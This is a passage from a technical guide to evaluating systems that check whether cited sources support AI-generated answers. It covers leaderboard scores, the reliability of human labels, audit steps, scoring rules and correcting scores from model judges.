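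LLM-AggreFact can keep the natural proportions because balanced accuracy does not depend on them. On a set that is half supported, it equals ordinary accuracy. The AttributionBench results can therefore be converted by subtracting the two error percentages from 100. These are the converted scores of GPT-4 without written reasoning, next to its scores in *MiniCheck*:

| Dataset | AttributionBench | LLM-AggreFact |
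|---|---|---|
| ExpertQA | 59.2 | 59.2 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 63.3 | 67.6 |
| LFQA | 72.6 | 83.1 |

The prompts and samples differ, so the exact match on ExpertQA is partly luck. Still, two research groups processed ExpertQA independently and both found that GPT-4 scored only about nine points above guessing, so a mistake in the merging is unlikely to be the cause of the low scores. GPT-4 did better on LFQA and Stanford-GenSearch with the longer evidence, possibly because the shorter versions had lost text the raters relied on.

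The two collections also seem to differ in which ExpertQA claims they include. LLM-AggreFact includes only claims whose support an expert graded as complete, partial or incomplete, and about 1,560 of these count as unsupported. AttributionBench has 5,524 examples from ExpertQA, half of them (2,762) unsupported, so about 1,200 of the unsupported examples must have come from elsewhere. The most likely source is claims that experts marked as having no citation or a link that did not open, since AttributionBench's rule converts every label except full support to "not attributable". The experts had nothing to read for these claims, so if a program did fetch text for one, the text might support it. A tester can match the examples with the original ExpertQA files and leave these claims out.

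*MiniCheck* also explains why some well-known datasets are missing from LLM-AggreFact. HaluEval and SummEdits contain errors that a model was instructed to make, which differ from the errors models make unprompted. FActScore's annotators could search for articles beyond those an evaluator would receive, so their labels might not match the evaluator's evidence.

### Scores of recent evaluators

LLM-AggreFact has a public leaderboard, so progress is easier to follow there. It ranks systems by the plain average of their balanced accuracy on the eleven datasets, and systems may not adjust their thresholds for individual datasets. The scores here for the two oldest models come from *MiniCheck*, the score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from *HalluGuard* (2025), a paper on small checking models, and the scores for the 2026 systems from Hobbs and Hinson. AggreFact-CNN consists of summaries of news articles.

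| Evaluator | Year | ExpertQA | AggreFact-CNN | Stanford-GenSearch | LFQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 2023 | 56.8 | 49.4 | 61.8 | 75.9 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 59.2 | 66.7 | 67.6 | 83.1 | 75.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 60.9 | 67.6 | 71.4 | 85.6 | 77.2 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 2026 | 59.9 | 67.2 | 76.9 | 89.2 | 78.7 |
| Clef | 2026 | 59.0 | 67.3 | 78.6 | 89.0 | 79.0 |
| nimble-v4-max | 2026 | 60.4 | 67.6 | 75.9 | 89.0 | 79.5 |
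| Hobbs and Hinson's combined checker | 2026 | 60.0 | 76.5 | 77.5 | 89.3 | 79.5 |

(The averages for Gemini Pro and GPT-4 cover the original ten datasets. Adding RAGTruth raised the average of another model from that time, Claude 3 Opus, from 74.1 to 74.8.)

Jev, Clef and nimble-v4-max are "decision models", a type of product that several companies introduced in 2026. They answer a closed question with a probability and do not write text. Decision models held the top five places in November 2026.

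ExpertQA is still the hardest part of the collection. Each of the six leading systems scored lowest on it, by 3.7 to 8.3 points. In 2024, some models, including Gemini Pro, scored lower on AggreFact-CNN than on ExpertQA. Since then, scores have risen on the other datasets but hardly changed on ExpertQA, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 60.9 is higher than any of the six leaders' scores.

Few of the top systems on the leaderboard are general-purpose models, so it is weak evidence of how well the strongest of those models perform. Two small tests provide some more evidence. Hobbs and Hinson ran one such model, unnamed, on 2,992 claims. It averaged 79.6, about the same as the leaders, and scored 60.3 on ExpertQA, again its lowest result. The sample had only 272 claims from each dataset. Their combined checker scored 63.2 on the same ExpertQA claims but 60.0 on the full set, so scores on the sample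 could easily be off by three points.

The other test, in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026), compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with Jev on 495 claims from the development set, 45 from each dataset. GPT-6 Astra averaged 73.8 and Jev 73.3, a difference well within the margin of error. These scores are not comparable with those on the leaderboard, where Jev has 78.7 on the full test set. More reasoning effort raised GPT-6 Astra's average by only 0.3 points, but the prompt forbade written reasoning in both versions.

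GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1 on ExpertQA, worse than guessing. Do Rosario and Atef warn against quoting results for single datasets, and this one includes only eight unsupported claims, so changing the verdict on one of them shifts the score by more than six points. The direction of the errors is more informative. With 37 supported and eight unsupported claims, the model could score 46.1 only by accepting 11 of the 37 and rejecting five of the eight, so it rejected 26 claims that experts had accepted. GPT-4 had mostly made the opposite error on ExpertQA in AttributionBench. The prompt probably contributed to GPT-6 Astra's rejections, because it required the model to reject a claim if any important part was missing from the evidence, whereas ExpertQA's specialists could fill small gaps from their own knowledge.

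The two averages are nearly tied, but Jev and GPT-6 Astra make different errors. Over all eleven datasets, Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims and GPT-6 Astra accepted 14.1%, but Jev rejected fewer supported claims. GPT-6 Astra is therefore the better choice for catching bad citations, and Jev for avoiding false alarms. Jev also cost 187 times less.

The method of averaging also affects the score. Jev's score rose from 73.3 to 79.3 when Do Rosario and Atef pooled all 495 claims before calculating balanced accuracy. On the full test set, pooling would give RAGTruth more than half the weight, because it supplies 16,371 of the 29,320 claims.

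Small differences on the leaderboard are not reliable. The top five systems are within one point of each other, and Hobbs and Hinson estimate a 95% interval of about two points for their own average. The test labels are public, so any recent model may have seen them in training. ExpertQA lowers nimble-v4-max's average by about two points and the other leaders' by similar amounts, so it hardly affects the ranking. The six leaders differ by only 1.6 points on it, which amounts to 0.15 points of the average. The separate scores on Stanford-GenSearch and LFQA are more useful for choosing an evaluator for cited answers than the overall average, because most of that average comes from summaries and other material without citations.

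## Checking whether the human labels can be relied on

When an evaluator disagrees with a dataset's human labels, sometimes the raters made a mistake, and sometimes they had read text that the evaluator never received. If the leading evaluators are only a few points apart, these cases can decide which one ranks first.

### How many people judged each claim

| Dataset | Who judged | Verdicts per item | Check on the labels |
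|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | Trained raters | Five | Majority vote |
| BEGIN | Trained annotators | Three | Majority vote, alpha of 0.70 |
| LFQA | Ten crowd workers who had passed a test | Three | Majority vote, alpha of 0.71 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 34 crowd workers | One, but three for 250 answers | Pairs of raters agreed 82% of the time in that sample |
| ExpertQA | The specialist who wrote the question | One | The researchers reviewed answers to 120 questions |

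Four trained annotators labelled HAGRID, and Yue and colleagues labelled AttrEval-GenSearch themselves. If the released files contain only one verdict per item, a tester should treat each verdict as one person's opinion.

Krippendorff's alpha compares how often raters disagree (*D*ₒ) with how often they would disagree if they gave out the same mix of labels at random (*D*ₑ):

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

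An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose pairs of raters disagree on 15% of claims. If half of the labels are "supported", the disagreement expected by chance is 50% and alpha is 0.70. If 90% are "supported", the expected disagreement is 18% and alpha falls to 0.17. The 82% for Stanford-GenSearch is raw agreement, so it can't be compared directly with the two alphas.

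Raters can also agree on a wrong label. Nahum and colleagues quote the alpha for BEGIN but found many wrong labels in its older copy. They also paid three loosely screened crowd workers per example to judge 400 examples from four datasets. Of the texts that all three accepted, 37.9% were inconsistent with the source according to both the original and the corrected label. LFQA's ten workers had to pass a qualification test, so they were probably more careful, but their unanimous labels could still be wrong.

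ExpertQA did not get second opinions from other specialists. Instead, Malaviya and colleagues checked the labels for 60 questions in medicine and 60 in engineering and technology, fields in which they have expertise. They agreed with more than 85% of the labels for most properties, but the check covered only two of the 32 fields. They could also see each label when deciding whether they agreed with it, which makes agreement more likely than if they had judged the claim afresh.

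### How high a score on LFQA can go

Three workers labeled each LFQA sentence. All three agreed on 70% of the sentences, and two of the three agreed on about 26%. Chen and colleagues dropped the remaining 3.4%, where each worker chose a different label.

To estimate human performance, they merged partial support with no support, treated one worker's verdicts as predictions and scored them against another's. The average accuracy was 88.6%, compared with 82.6% for the T5 model. (The paper's introduction puts the gap at 15% in accuracy, but its results table shows six points.)

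It would be wrong to read 88.6% as the highest score an evaluator can reach, because evaluators compete against the majority label and not against one worker. Let *u* be the share of sentences on which all three workers agree after the merging. On the others they split two to one, so one pair in three agrees:

*u* + (1 − *u*)/3 = 0.886, which gives *u* ≈ 0.83

On average, a single worker matches the majority label on all of the unanimous sentences (83%) and two-thirds of the split ones (17%), which gives an agreement rate of 0.83 + 0.17 × 2/3 ≈ 94%. This is slightly too high because the worker's own vote counts towards the majority. Still, an evaluator that gets 90% of LFQA's labels right has not outperformed people.

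Workers agree least about the sentences a tester most needs to find, those without full support. On WebGPT's answers, the workers' accuracy against each other was 93.1%, lower than the 94.9% from accepting every sentence, and their F1 on the sentences without full support was only 49.9. So when a system cites carefully and few sentences fail, people often disagree about which ones fail.

LFQA's labels contain plain mistakes as well. Chen and colleagues reread 107 sentences labelled unsupported and found annotation errors in 15 of them (14%), none of which came from WebGPT. If the same rate applied to the unsupported half of AttributionBench's LFQA examples, 7% of all those labels would be wrong, and an evaluator with perfect judgement would score about 93%. The best trained model already has a macro-F1 of 90.5.

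### A study of 321 errors on AttributionBench

Li and colleagues read 321 cases in which GPT-3.5, prompted to explain its reasoning, disagreed with the human label.

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| The model missed or misread a detail | 66.0% |
| The evidence lacked context, or a reference in it was ambiguous | 15.6% |
| The label did not fit the stored evidence | 11.2% |
| Other, such as arithmetic or a misunderstanding of the task | 7.2% |

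When GPT-3.5 wrongly accepted a claim, it had missed a detail of the claim in 43% of cases and drawn an unjustified inference in 41%. In a typical example of a missed detail, it accepted the claim that an important Party member became a traitor, although the evidence described a Party leader who "fell out of favor with the regime". When GPT-3.5 wrongly rejected a claim, it had usually misread the evidence or failed to make an inference that people make easily.

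The second and third rows add up to 26.8%, which Li and colleagues attribute to raters having more information than the model. As they point out, this does not mean that a quarter of the labels are wrong, because a label can be right for a rater who had read the earlier claims and the whole web page, even if the stored excerpt is not enough to reach it.

The percentages are also shares of the model's errors, not of all the labels. GPT-3.5 disagreed with about 28% of the labels in the test set. If the sample were typical, missing information would affect 26.8% of that 28%, or 7.5% of all examples, and label problems would affect about 3%. These figures are rough because the researchers took at most 50 errors from each dataset, so HAGRID and ExpertQA supplied more than half of the model's errors but less than a third of the sample. The researchers also examined no examples on which the model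 and the label agreed, although both can be wrong.

These problems would make up a larger share of a better evaluator's errors. If the evaluator made half as many mistakes over details and everything else stayed the same, their share would rise from 26.8% to 40%. Inspecting errors by hand is therefore more worthwhile with a strong evaluator than it was with GPT-3.5.

### Two disputed examples

As their example of a label problem, Li and colleagues give the claim that Ireland last qualified for the World Cup in 2002, which raters accepted. In the stored evidence, Ireland's next possible appearance is in 2026 and their last was "24 years earlier". GPT-3.5 rejected the claim and dated the last appearance to 1994. Li and colleagues think the raters' verdict cannot be reached from this excerpt, but suggest that the original page may support the claim.

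But 2026 minus 24 is 2002, and AIS allows simple arithmetic. A strict rater could object that the excerpt doesn't name the tournament. Otherwise the label looks right, and GPT-3.5 failed to do the subtraction.

The example of an ambiguous reference is the claim that Kellie Pickler won season 16 of *Dancing with the Stars*. The evidence has that season as its title, and its text includes the words "Pickler and her partner Derek Hough won the competition". GPT-3.5 accepted the claim, but the label is "not attributable" because, according to Li and colleagues, the first name is missing. Many readers would agree with GPT-3.5, because there is little doubt who "Pickler" is. Three of five raters in the original AIS study were just as strict about the passage in which Ann Veneman appears only as "veneman".

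If both published examples are debatable, the border between the categories is too. Li and colleagues also report no agreement figure for their sorting, so the 15.6% and 11.2% are best read as a sign that the problem is common, not as measurements of two separate causes.

### When raters read more than the evaluator

Suppose a web page has the heading "Port Ellery lighthouse", and its third paragraph begins "The board wired it in 1931." A rater who opens the page to check the claim that the lighthouse got electric light in 1931 will mark it as supported. If the dataset stores only the third paragraph, an evaluator's input doesn't include what the board wired. The evaluator can reasonably reject the claim, but this counts as an error because it disagrees with the rater's label.

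A claim can also lose its context when it is separated from its answer. Raters usually read an answer in order, so they know what a word like "it" refers to. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) had a language model read claims without their evidence and remove any that could not be checked as written, such as "This is not considered overpopulation." In random samples of 100 claims from each dataset, the model removed 63 from ExpertQA, 68 from LFQA and 59 from Stanford-GenSearch. The researchers set the filter to err on the side of removing claims, so the true shares of uncheckable claims are lower.

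Such a label is correct and should be kept. The remedy is to restore the context the rater had by adding the page title, the surrounding paragraphs or the previous sentence of the answer, though this may not be possible for claims whose support is spread over a whole page.

### Corrected labels and changed rankings

Seo and colleagues also measured how doubtful labels affect a comparison of evaluators. They took 1,749 claims from 14 datasets, the eleven in LLM-AggreFact and three others, with roughly equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. Four language models judged every claim and explained their verdicts. When a model disagreed with the label, another model checked its explanation for completeness, logic and faithfulness to the evidence. This left 344 cases, and two of the researchers read each one.

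They found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of all claims) and 159 ambiguous cases (9.1%). In the other 68 cases, the language model was wrong. These judgements were difficult even for people who spent about four minutes on each case. The two readers at first agreed on only 52.4% of them, and needed a second round to separate slips from real ambiguity.

The ambiguous cases fall into four main categories, and examples from the seven datasets fit each of them:

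| Source of the ambiguity | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or indirect context | 37.7% | The evidence names only "Pickler" |
| Wording with several readings | 29.6% | *Patternmaster* as the "first" book of its series |
| Knowledge outside the evidence | 20.1% | Calcium carbonate is an alkali |
| Precision of numbers | 10.1% | A salary of $131,930 against $132,147 |

Seo and colleagues then corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous claims. The changes to three of the datasets show which labels were in doubt:

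| Dataset | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Removed as ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertQA | 50 → 57 | 50 → 29 | 14 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 50 → 57 | 50 → 35 | 8 |
| LFQA | 50 → 49 | 50 → 41 | 10 |

At least 21 of the 50 "unsupported" labels from ExpertQA were wrong or ambiguous, as were at least 15 from Stanford-GenSearch and nine from LFQA. OpenAI's o1 had a macro-F1 of 83.8 on the remaining 86 ExpertQA claims, while evaluators rarely score far above 60 on the full dataset.

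The ranking changed as well. These are the macro-F1 scores of the top six of nine evaluators, none of which had helped to find the doubtful labels:

| Evaluator | Original labels | Rank | After the clean-up | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
| MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |
| Qwen 32B, trained to reason | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 |
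| Llama 70B, trained to reason | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 |
| Qwen 32B | 68.9 | 6 | 81.2 | 6 |

MiniCheck scored slightly higher than o1 on the original labels but four points lower on the cleaned ones. The gaps between MiniCheck and the models next to it in the final ranking are too small to matter. A small trained model also did worse relative to other models when Nahum and colleagues corrected their labels.

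Part of this shift comes from the method. Researchers reread a label only if a language model's verdict differed from it, so every correction moved the labels towards a language model's verdict. Removing ambiguous cases also removed claims on which a model had been marked wrong. Both steps raise language models' scores, and probably most help models whose verdicts resemble those of the four used to find labels to recheck. The researchers also saw the model's explanation before deciding, which may have swayed them, whereas Nahum and colleagues' experts judged blind.

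The method may also explain why so many of the doubtful labels were "unsupported". Language models tend to accept too much as supported, so the labels they disagree with are mostly "unsupported" ones. But people also label unsupported text as supported. When Nahum and colleagues' two experts settled their disagreements, 69.3% of the changes were from "consistent" to "inconsistent", usually because one expert noticed a problem that the other missed. If a language model misses the same problem, it won't flag the label.

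Seo and colleagues warn against applying their figure of 16% wrong or ambiguous labels to the full datasets, because they had filtered and balanced the claims first.

Ambiguous claims mainly test how strict an evaluator is. Without examples in its prompt, o1 accepted 87% of the claims with ambiguous context, and with nine worked examples it accepted 60%. Neither figure is better, since the right answer is unclear. But on a dataset with strict raters, o1 would score higher with the examples without understanding the text any better.

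### A short audit

A tester can check a dataset in a day or two, before relying on a score:

1. Look up how many people judged each item. If the files include the separate verdicts, calculate the agreement for the class of interest, and not only for the whole dataset.
2. Run two strong evaluators from different companies. Set aside the claims on which at least one of them disagrees with the label, and start with the confident disagreements. When Nahum and colleagues' combined models were more than 95% confident, over two-thirds of the labels they disputed were wrong.
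3. Draw 50 of the disputed claims at random, and at least 50 of the undisputed ones. Have two people judge them from exactly the text the evaluator received, without seeing the label or any model's verdict.
4. If their verdict differs from the label, open the original page and the full answer. Correct the label if it is wrong either way, restore the missing text if that explains the label, and mark the claim as ambiguous if the two people still disagree after discussing it.
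5. Estimate the share of wrong labels in the whole dataset. If *d* is the disputed share, and *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the error rates in the disputed and undisputed samples, the estimate is *d* × *e*₁ + (1 − *d*) × *e*₂. With 20% disputed, 15 errors in 50 disputed claims and one in 50 undisputed ones, it is 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.02, or 7.6%. The second term is uncertain, because one error in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%, so extra effort is best spent on undisputed claims.
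6. Score the evaluators on the audited claims with the original labels, with the corrected ones, and without the ambiguous claims. If the order of two evaluators depends on the version, treat them as tied.

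## Calculating an attribution score and reading what it means

Two testers can correctly calculate scores 30 points apart from the same human verdicts if they differ on what earns credit and what they divide by. An evaluator's score can shift by a similar amount depending on the share of unsupported claims in the test data.

### Partial support

Let *F* be the share of sentences with full support, *P* the share with partial support and *w* the credit for partial support. The score is

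*F* + *w* × *P*

In LFQA, *F* is 59%, *P* is 6%, and the other 35% of the sentences have no support. The score is 59% under a strict rule (*w* = 0), 62% with half credit (*w* = 0.5) and 65% under a lenient rule (*w* = 1).

AttributionBench uses the strict rule. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, gave half credit when scoring answers that research groups submitted to TREC, a yearly search evaluation supported by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *MAVIS* (2025), a benchmark of long answers to questions about images, also gives half credit.

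The rule can change the order of two systems. In LFQA it does so for the two models that wrote without documents:

| Model | Full | Partial | Strict | Half credit | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 22% | 8% | 22% | 26% | 30% |
| Alpaca | 23% | 6% | 23% | 26% | 29% |

The gaps here are too small to matter, but they would be larger for a system whose citations often support most but not all of a sentence. Half credit can also give very different systems the same score. A system with 62% full support and no partial support scores 62%, as does one with 24% full and 76% partial support. Publishing the shares of full, partial and no support shows the difference and lets readers apply their own scoring rule.

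Labels with the same name can also have different definitions. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026), a paper on how much text a citation should point to, includes a prompt for a language model that judges support. The prompt defines "fully supported" as support for "most information in the statement", although it adds that the statement and parts of the source should be almost identical. A model following this definition could accept a sentence with one unsupported date, but the same sentence would fail under AIS.

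### Sentences with several citations

Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence that lists improved cardiovascular health and lowered cholesterol as benefits of cycling, and cites two pages. The first page supports only the cardiovascular benefit, and the second only the cholesterol benefit. How much credit this sentence gets depends on how the judge combines the pages. The last column shows the score of a hypothetical system in which 30% of the sentences are like this one and a single page fully supports each of the others.

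| Rule | Credit for the sentence | System score |
|---|---|---|
| Every cited page must support the whole sentence | 0 | 70% |
| Judge only the first cited page, with half credit for partial support | 0.5 | 85% |
| Average the credit of the cited pages | 0.5 | 85% |
| Read all the cited pages together | 1 | 100% |

HAGRID uses the first rule. According to *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025), a paper on evaluating answers that draw on text and video, so does a scoring method called ARGUE, whereas another method, ALCE, considers the cited documents together. *MAVIS* uses the last rule for recall and the averaging rule for precision, so the cycling sentence gets full marks for recall and half marks for precision.

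TREC's human assessors judged only the first cited document, which saves a lot of reading but makes the score depend on citation order. A sentence gets no credit if it cites an irrelevant source before a perfect one, but gets full credit if it cites a perfect source followed by five irrelevant ones.

Some systems shorten the retrieved text before a model writes from it, so citations can be scored against either the original or the shortened text. Suppose the original page says the harbour board planned to wire the Port Ellery lighthouse in 1931, but the shortened version says the board wired it. An answer that says the board wired the lighthouse is supported by the shortened text but not by the original page. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) scores citations both ways and uses the term "attribution laundering" for credit that an answer gets only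 when it is checked against the shortened text. The paper warns that its method can also miss support that exists in the original, because the same NLI model both finds the original passages and scores them.

### From sentences to whole answers

HAGRID passes an answer only if every sentence in it has support. If a share *p* of a system's sentences have support and failures are independent, *p*ⁿ of its *n*-sentence answers will pass. When *p* is 90%, 73% of three-sentence answers pass, compared with 54% of answers of ExpertQA's average length (5.79 claims) and 35% of ten-sentence answers.

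Failures are rarely independent, since one badly chosen page can leave several sentences of the same answer unsupported. For example, if every answer has three sentences and 90% of all sentences are supported, 70% of answers are fully supported when each failing answer has one unsupported sentence, and 90% are when all three sentences in each failing answer are unsupported. Converting between sentence scores and answer scores therefore requires the individual labels.

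A tester who reports a sentence score still has to choose between pooling all the sentences and averaging the scores of the answers. Take a two-sentence answer with full support for both sentences and a ten-sentence answer with support for five:

- Pooled, the score is 7 out of 12, or 58%.
- Averaged over the two answers, it is (100% + 50%) / 2, or 75%.

Pooling the sentences from all answers gives a score for the typical sentence, while averaging the answers' individual scores gives one for the typical answer. If a system's long answers score lower than its short ones, the average will be higher than the pooled score, because long answers contribute more sentences to the pool.

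The same choice arises for citations. *From Retrieval to Customer Context* (2026), an evaluation of systems that analyse customer feedback, pools the pairs of claims and customer records that its judges check, so that a citation with one pair doesn't count as much as a citation with 15. If the single pair is good and only three of the 15 are, the pooled score is 4 out of 16, or 25%, while the average of the two citations' scores is 60%.

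### What the score is divided by

Suppose a search engine receives 100 questions. It answers 80 of them with five sentences each and declines to answer the other 20. Of the 400 sentences, 40 need no citation and have none (such as "Would you like to know more?"). Another 60 need a citation but lack one, and the remaining 300 have at least one. Raters find that the citations fully support 240 of those 300.

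| What the tester leaves out | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with each refusal counted as five unsupported sentences | 240 / 500 | 48% |
| Refusals | 240 / 400 | 60% |
| Refusals and sentences that need no citation | 240 / 360 | 67% |
| Refusals and all uncited sentences | 240 / 300 | 80% |

The same adjustments apply to published results. In the Stanford audit, NeevaAI had a citation recall of 67.6%, against 58.7% for Bing Chat, but it declined 22.7% of the questions. If each missing answer counted as an unsupported answer of average length, NeevaAI would drop to about 52% and fall behind Bing Chat. Counting missing answers this way is harsh, because declining to answer doesn't mislead anyone. It is fairer to publish the share of questions answered next to the score. Liu and colleagues did this, and noted that declining hard questions could in principle raise a system's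 scores, although they did not find this in practice.

In ExpertQA, 18% of the claims that needed a citation had none in the answers from retrieve-then-read systems. If 80% of the cited claims were supported, the score would be 80% with the uncited claims left out and 66% with them counted as unsupported. The specialists also judged that about 17% to 22% of claims needed no citation, whereas the Stanford audit's rules exempt almost none. Using ExpertQA's exemptions therefore gives a smaller denominator than using the Stanford rules.

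The TREC results show how much uncited sentences can affect a ranking. Upadhyay and colleagues calculate weighted precision by dividing an answer's total credit by its number of judged citations, and weighted recall by dividing the same credit by its number of sentences. An answer with one fully supported sentence, one partially supported sentence and one uncited sentence has a total credit of 1.5, so its precision is 1.5 / 2, or 0.75, and its recall is 1.5 / 3, or 0.5. The submission grilllab-gpt45-gen had a precision of 0.51 and a recall of 0.31, which implies that about 60% of its sentences had citations. It ranked 17th of 55 submissions by precision and 41st by recall.

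A small denominator can also make a score look better than it is. *From Retrieval to Customer Context* gives 100% to a system that cites three obviously relevant records and nothing else. This is deliberate, to avoid penalizing systems for citing few records, but the paper reports the number of citations next to the scores and rates the strength of the evidence separately.

### When an evaluator produces the system score

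TREC's organisers had the submissions judged twice, by people and by GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model gave every submission a higher recall than the people did, but by very different amounts:

| Submission | People | GPT-OSS 120B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| nugget-generation | 77.8 | 82.2 | 4.4 |
| lg_nt_q4d12l3_c | 48.4 | 79.3 | 30.9 |
| grilllab-gpt45-gen | 30.7 | 34.8 | 4.0 |

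The model's scores are not interchangeable with human scores. The gap between the first two submissions was 29 points when people scored them and three points when the model did. Upadhyay and colleagues still consider the model reliable for ranking whole systems, because its ranking is broadly similar to the human one.

A score like this can be corrected if the evaluator's error rates are known. As in the section on AttributedQA, let *u* be the share of unsupported claims that the evaluator accepts and *v* the share of supported claims that it rejects. If it accepts a share *s* of all claims, the estimate of the true score *p* is

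*p* = (*s* − *u*) / (1 − *u* − *v*)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which dates from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. In its example, *u* is 30% and *v* is 10%, so the evaluator overrates systems with a true score below 75% and underrates those above it. The correction turns a reported score of 60% into (0.6 − 0.3) / 0.6, or 50%.

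The error rates have to come from a sample that people have labelled, and this adds uncertainty. If the evaluator judges *n* claims, and people have labelled *m*₀ unsupported and *m*₁ supported ones, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)²*u*(1 − *u*)/*m*₀ + *p*²*v*(1 − *v*)/*m*₁) / (1 − *u* − *v*)

With 1,000 judged claims and 100 labelled claims of each kind, the corrected 50% has a margin of about 10 points. Having people label 200 random claims, without the evaluator, would give a margin of only 7 points. If the evaluator had an error rate of only 5% on each kind of claim, the margin would be about 5 points, so using it would be worthwhile. Lee and colleagues work out more generally when an evaluator improves on human labels alone.

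The correction still works if the labelled sample has a different mix of supported and unsupported claims, provided the error rates are the same. Error rates often differ between systems, as the results of AutoAIS on ExpertQA showed, so each system needs its own labelled sample.

### How the share of unsupported claims changes an evaluator's score

If an evaluator catches 80% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 15% of supported ones, the share of its flags that are right depends on how many claims are unsupported. When 500 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, it flags 400 correctly and 75 wrongly, so 84% of its flags are right. When only 50 are unsupported, it flags 40 correctly and about 143 wrongly, so 22% are right.

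In LFQA, 5% of WebGPT's sentences lacked full support, so 5% is a realistic rate for a careful system. At that rate, the evaluator could wrongly flag no more than about 4% of the supported claims if half of its flags are to be right.

The usual measures react to the change in different ways:

| Measure | Half unsupported | 5% unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Flags that are right | 84% | 22% |
| Accuracy | 82.5 | 84.8 |
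| Balanced accuracy | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| F1 on the supported claims | 82.9 | 91.4 |
| Macro-F1 | 82.5 | 62.9 |

The evaluator makes each kind of error at the same rate in both columns, but only balanced accuracy stays the same. When unsupported claims become rare, F1 on the supported claims rises, while macro-F1 falls by 20 points because it includes F1 on the unsupported class. Macro-F1 scores are therefore comparable only if the label shares are similar.

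### Reading AttributionBench's error percentages

Li and colleagues give false positives and false negatives as percentages of all examples. On ExpertQA, GPT-3.5 with written reasoning has 23.0% false positives and 16.2% false negatives. Since each class makes up half of the examples, the error rates are

- 23.0 / 50, or 46% of the unsupported claims accepted
- 16.2 / 50, or 32% of the supported claims rejected.

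Doubling works only when the classes are balanced. In general, the divisor is the class's share of all examples. About 20% of the claims in LLM-AggreFact's version of ExpertQA are unsupported, so if false positives made up 10% of all examples, the evaluator would have accepted half of the unsupported claims.

The two percentages also show whether a change in macro-F1 came from better judgement or from greater leniency. When Li and colleagues trained the NLI model behind AutoAIS, its false negatives on ExpertQA fell from 27.3% to 11.3% and its false positives rose from 17.8% to 30.1%. Its macro-F1 rose only from 54.5 to 57.1.

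### Why ExpertQA gives 0.86 in one paper and 0.62 in another

Malaviya and colleagues trained the same NLI model on ExpertQA and report that its F1 rose from 0.53 to 0.86, a gain of 33 points. In AttributionBench, training improves the NLI model by less than three points, and no model has a macro-F1 above 61.8 on ExpertQA. Most of the difference between the two papers' results comes from the choice of measure and the mix of labels.

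The first figure covers only the supported class. The model's results in AttributionBench can be recalculated in the same way. For every 100 claims, it correctly accepted 38.7, wrongly accepted 30.1, wrongly rejected 11.3 and correctly rejected 19.9. Its F1 on the supported claims is

2 × 38.7 / (2 × 38.7 + 30.1 + 11.3) = 0.65

and its F1 on the unsupported claims is 0.49. The average of the two is the published 57.1.

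The label shares account for more of the gap. In AttributionBench, the model accepts 77% of the supported claims and 60% of the unsupported ones. If 80% of the claims were supported, as in LLM-AggreFact, these rates would give an F1 of 0.80 on the supported class. The score has now risen from 0.57 to 0.80 with no change in how the model judges claims. The remaining six points could come from differences in the training data, the selection of claims or the evidence text.

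Neither figure means that the model judges ExpertQA's claims well. An evaluator that accepts everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the supported share *q*, so its F1 on the supported class is

2*q* / (1 + *q*)

This baseline's F1 is 0.67 on balanced data and 0.95 if 90% of the claims are supported. It reaches 0.86, the trained model's F1, when *q* is about 75%. If more than three quarters of the claims in ExpertQA's test set are supported, the trained model scores lower than this baseline, which does not use the evidence.

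The calculation also works in the other direction. With a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.91, Malaviya and colleagues' model would do as follows on balanced data, depending on the supported share in their test set:

| Supported share in the test set | F1 from accepting everything | Unsupported claims the model accepts | Macro-F1 on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.82 | 47% | 0.71 |
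| 75% | 0.86 | 60% | 0.63 |
| 80% | 0.89 | 80% | 0.49 |

At 75%, the model would accept 60% of unsupported claims, the same share as in AttributionBench. Its macro-F1 would still be higher (0.63 against 0.57) because it accepts 91% of supported claims rather than 77%. LLM-AggreFact's 80% is probably somewhat too high for this purpose, because that collection excludes uncited claims.

### What to report with a score

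Anyone who publishes a system score should give:

- the unit that people or models judged (single facts, sentences or whole answers) and the share with full, partial and no support
- the rule for sentences with several citations, and for sentences with none
- the text the judge read, such as the whole page, an excerpt or a shortened version
- the denominator as a number, with separate counts of refusals, uncited sentences, exempt sentences and links that did not open
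- whether the score pools all the sentences or averages over answers
- the number of questions and answers, and a margin of error
- who judged. If it was a model, add its two error rates on human-labelled answers from the same system, and the corrected score.

For an evaluator score, the list is shorter:

- the name of the measure and, for F1, the class it covers
- the share of unsupported claims in the test data, and whether someone balanced the labels
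- the share of unsupported claims accepted and the share of supported claims rejected, each as a percentage of its own class
- the score of an evaluator that accepts every claim, on the same data and with the same measure.

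## Building a new test set for current search and research systems

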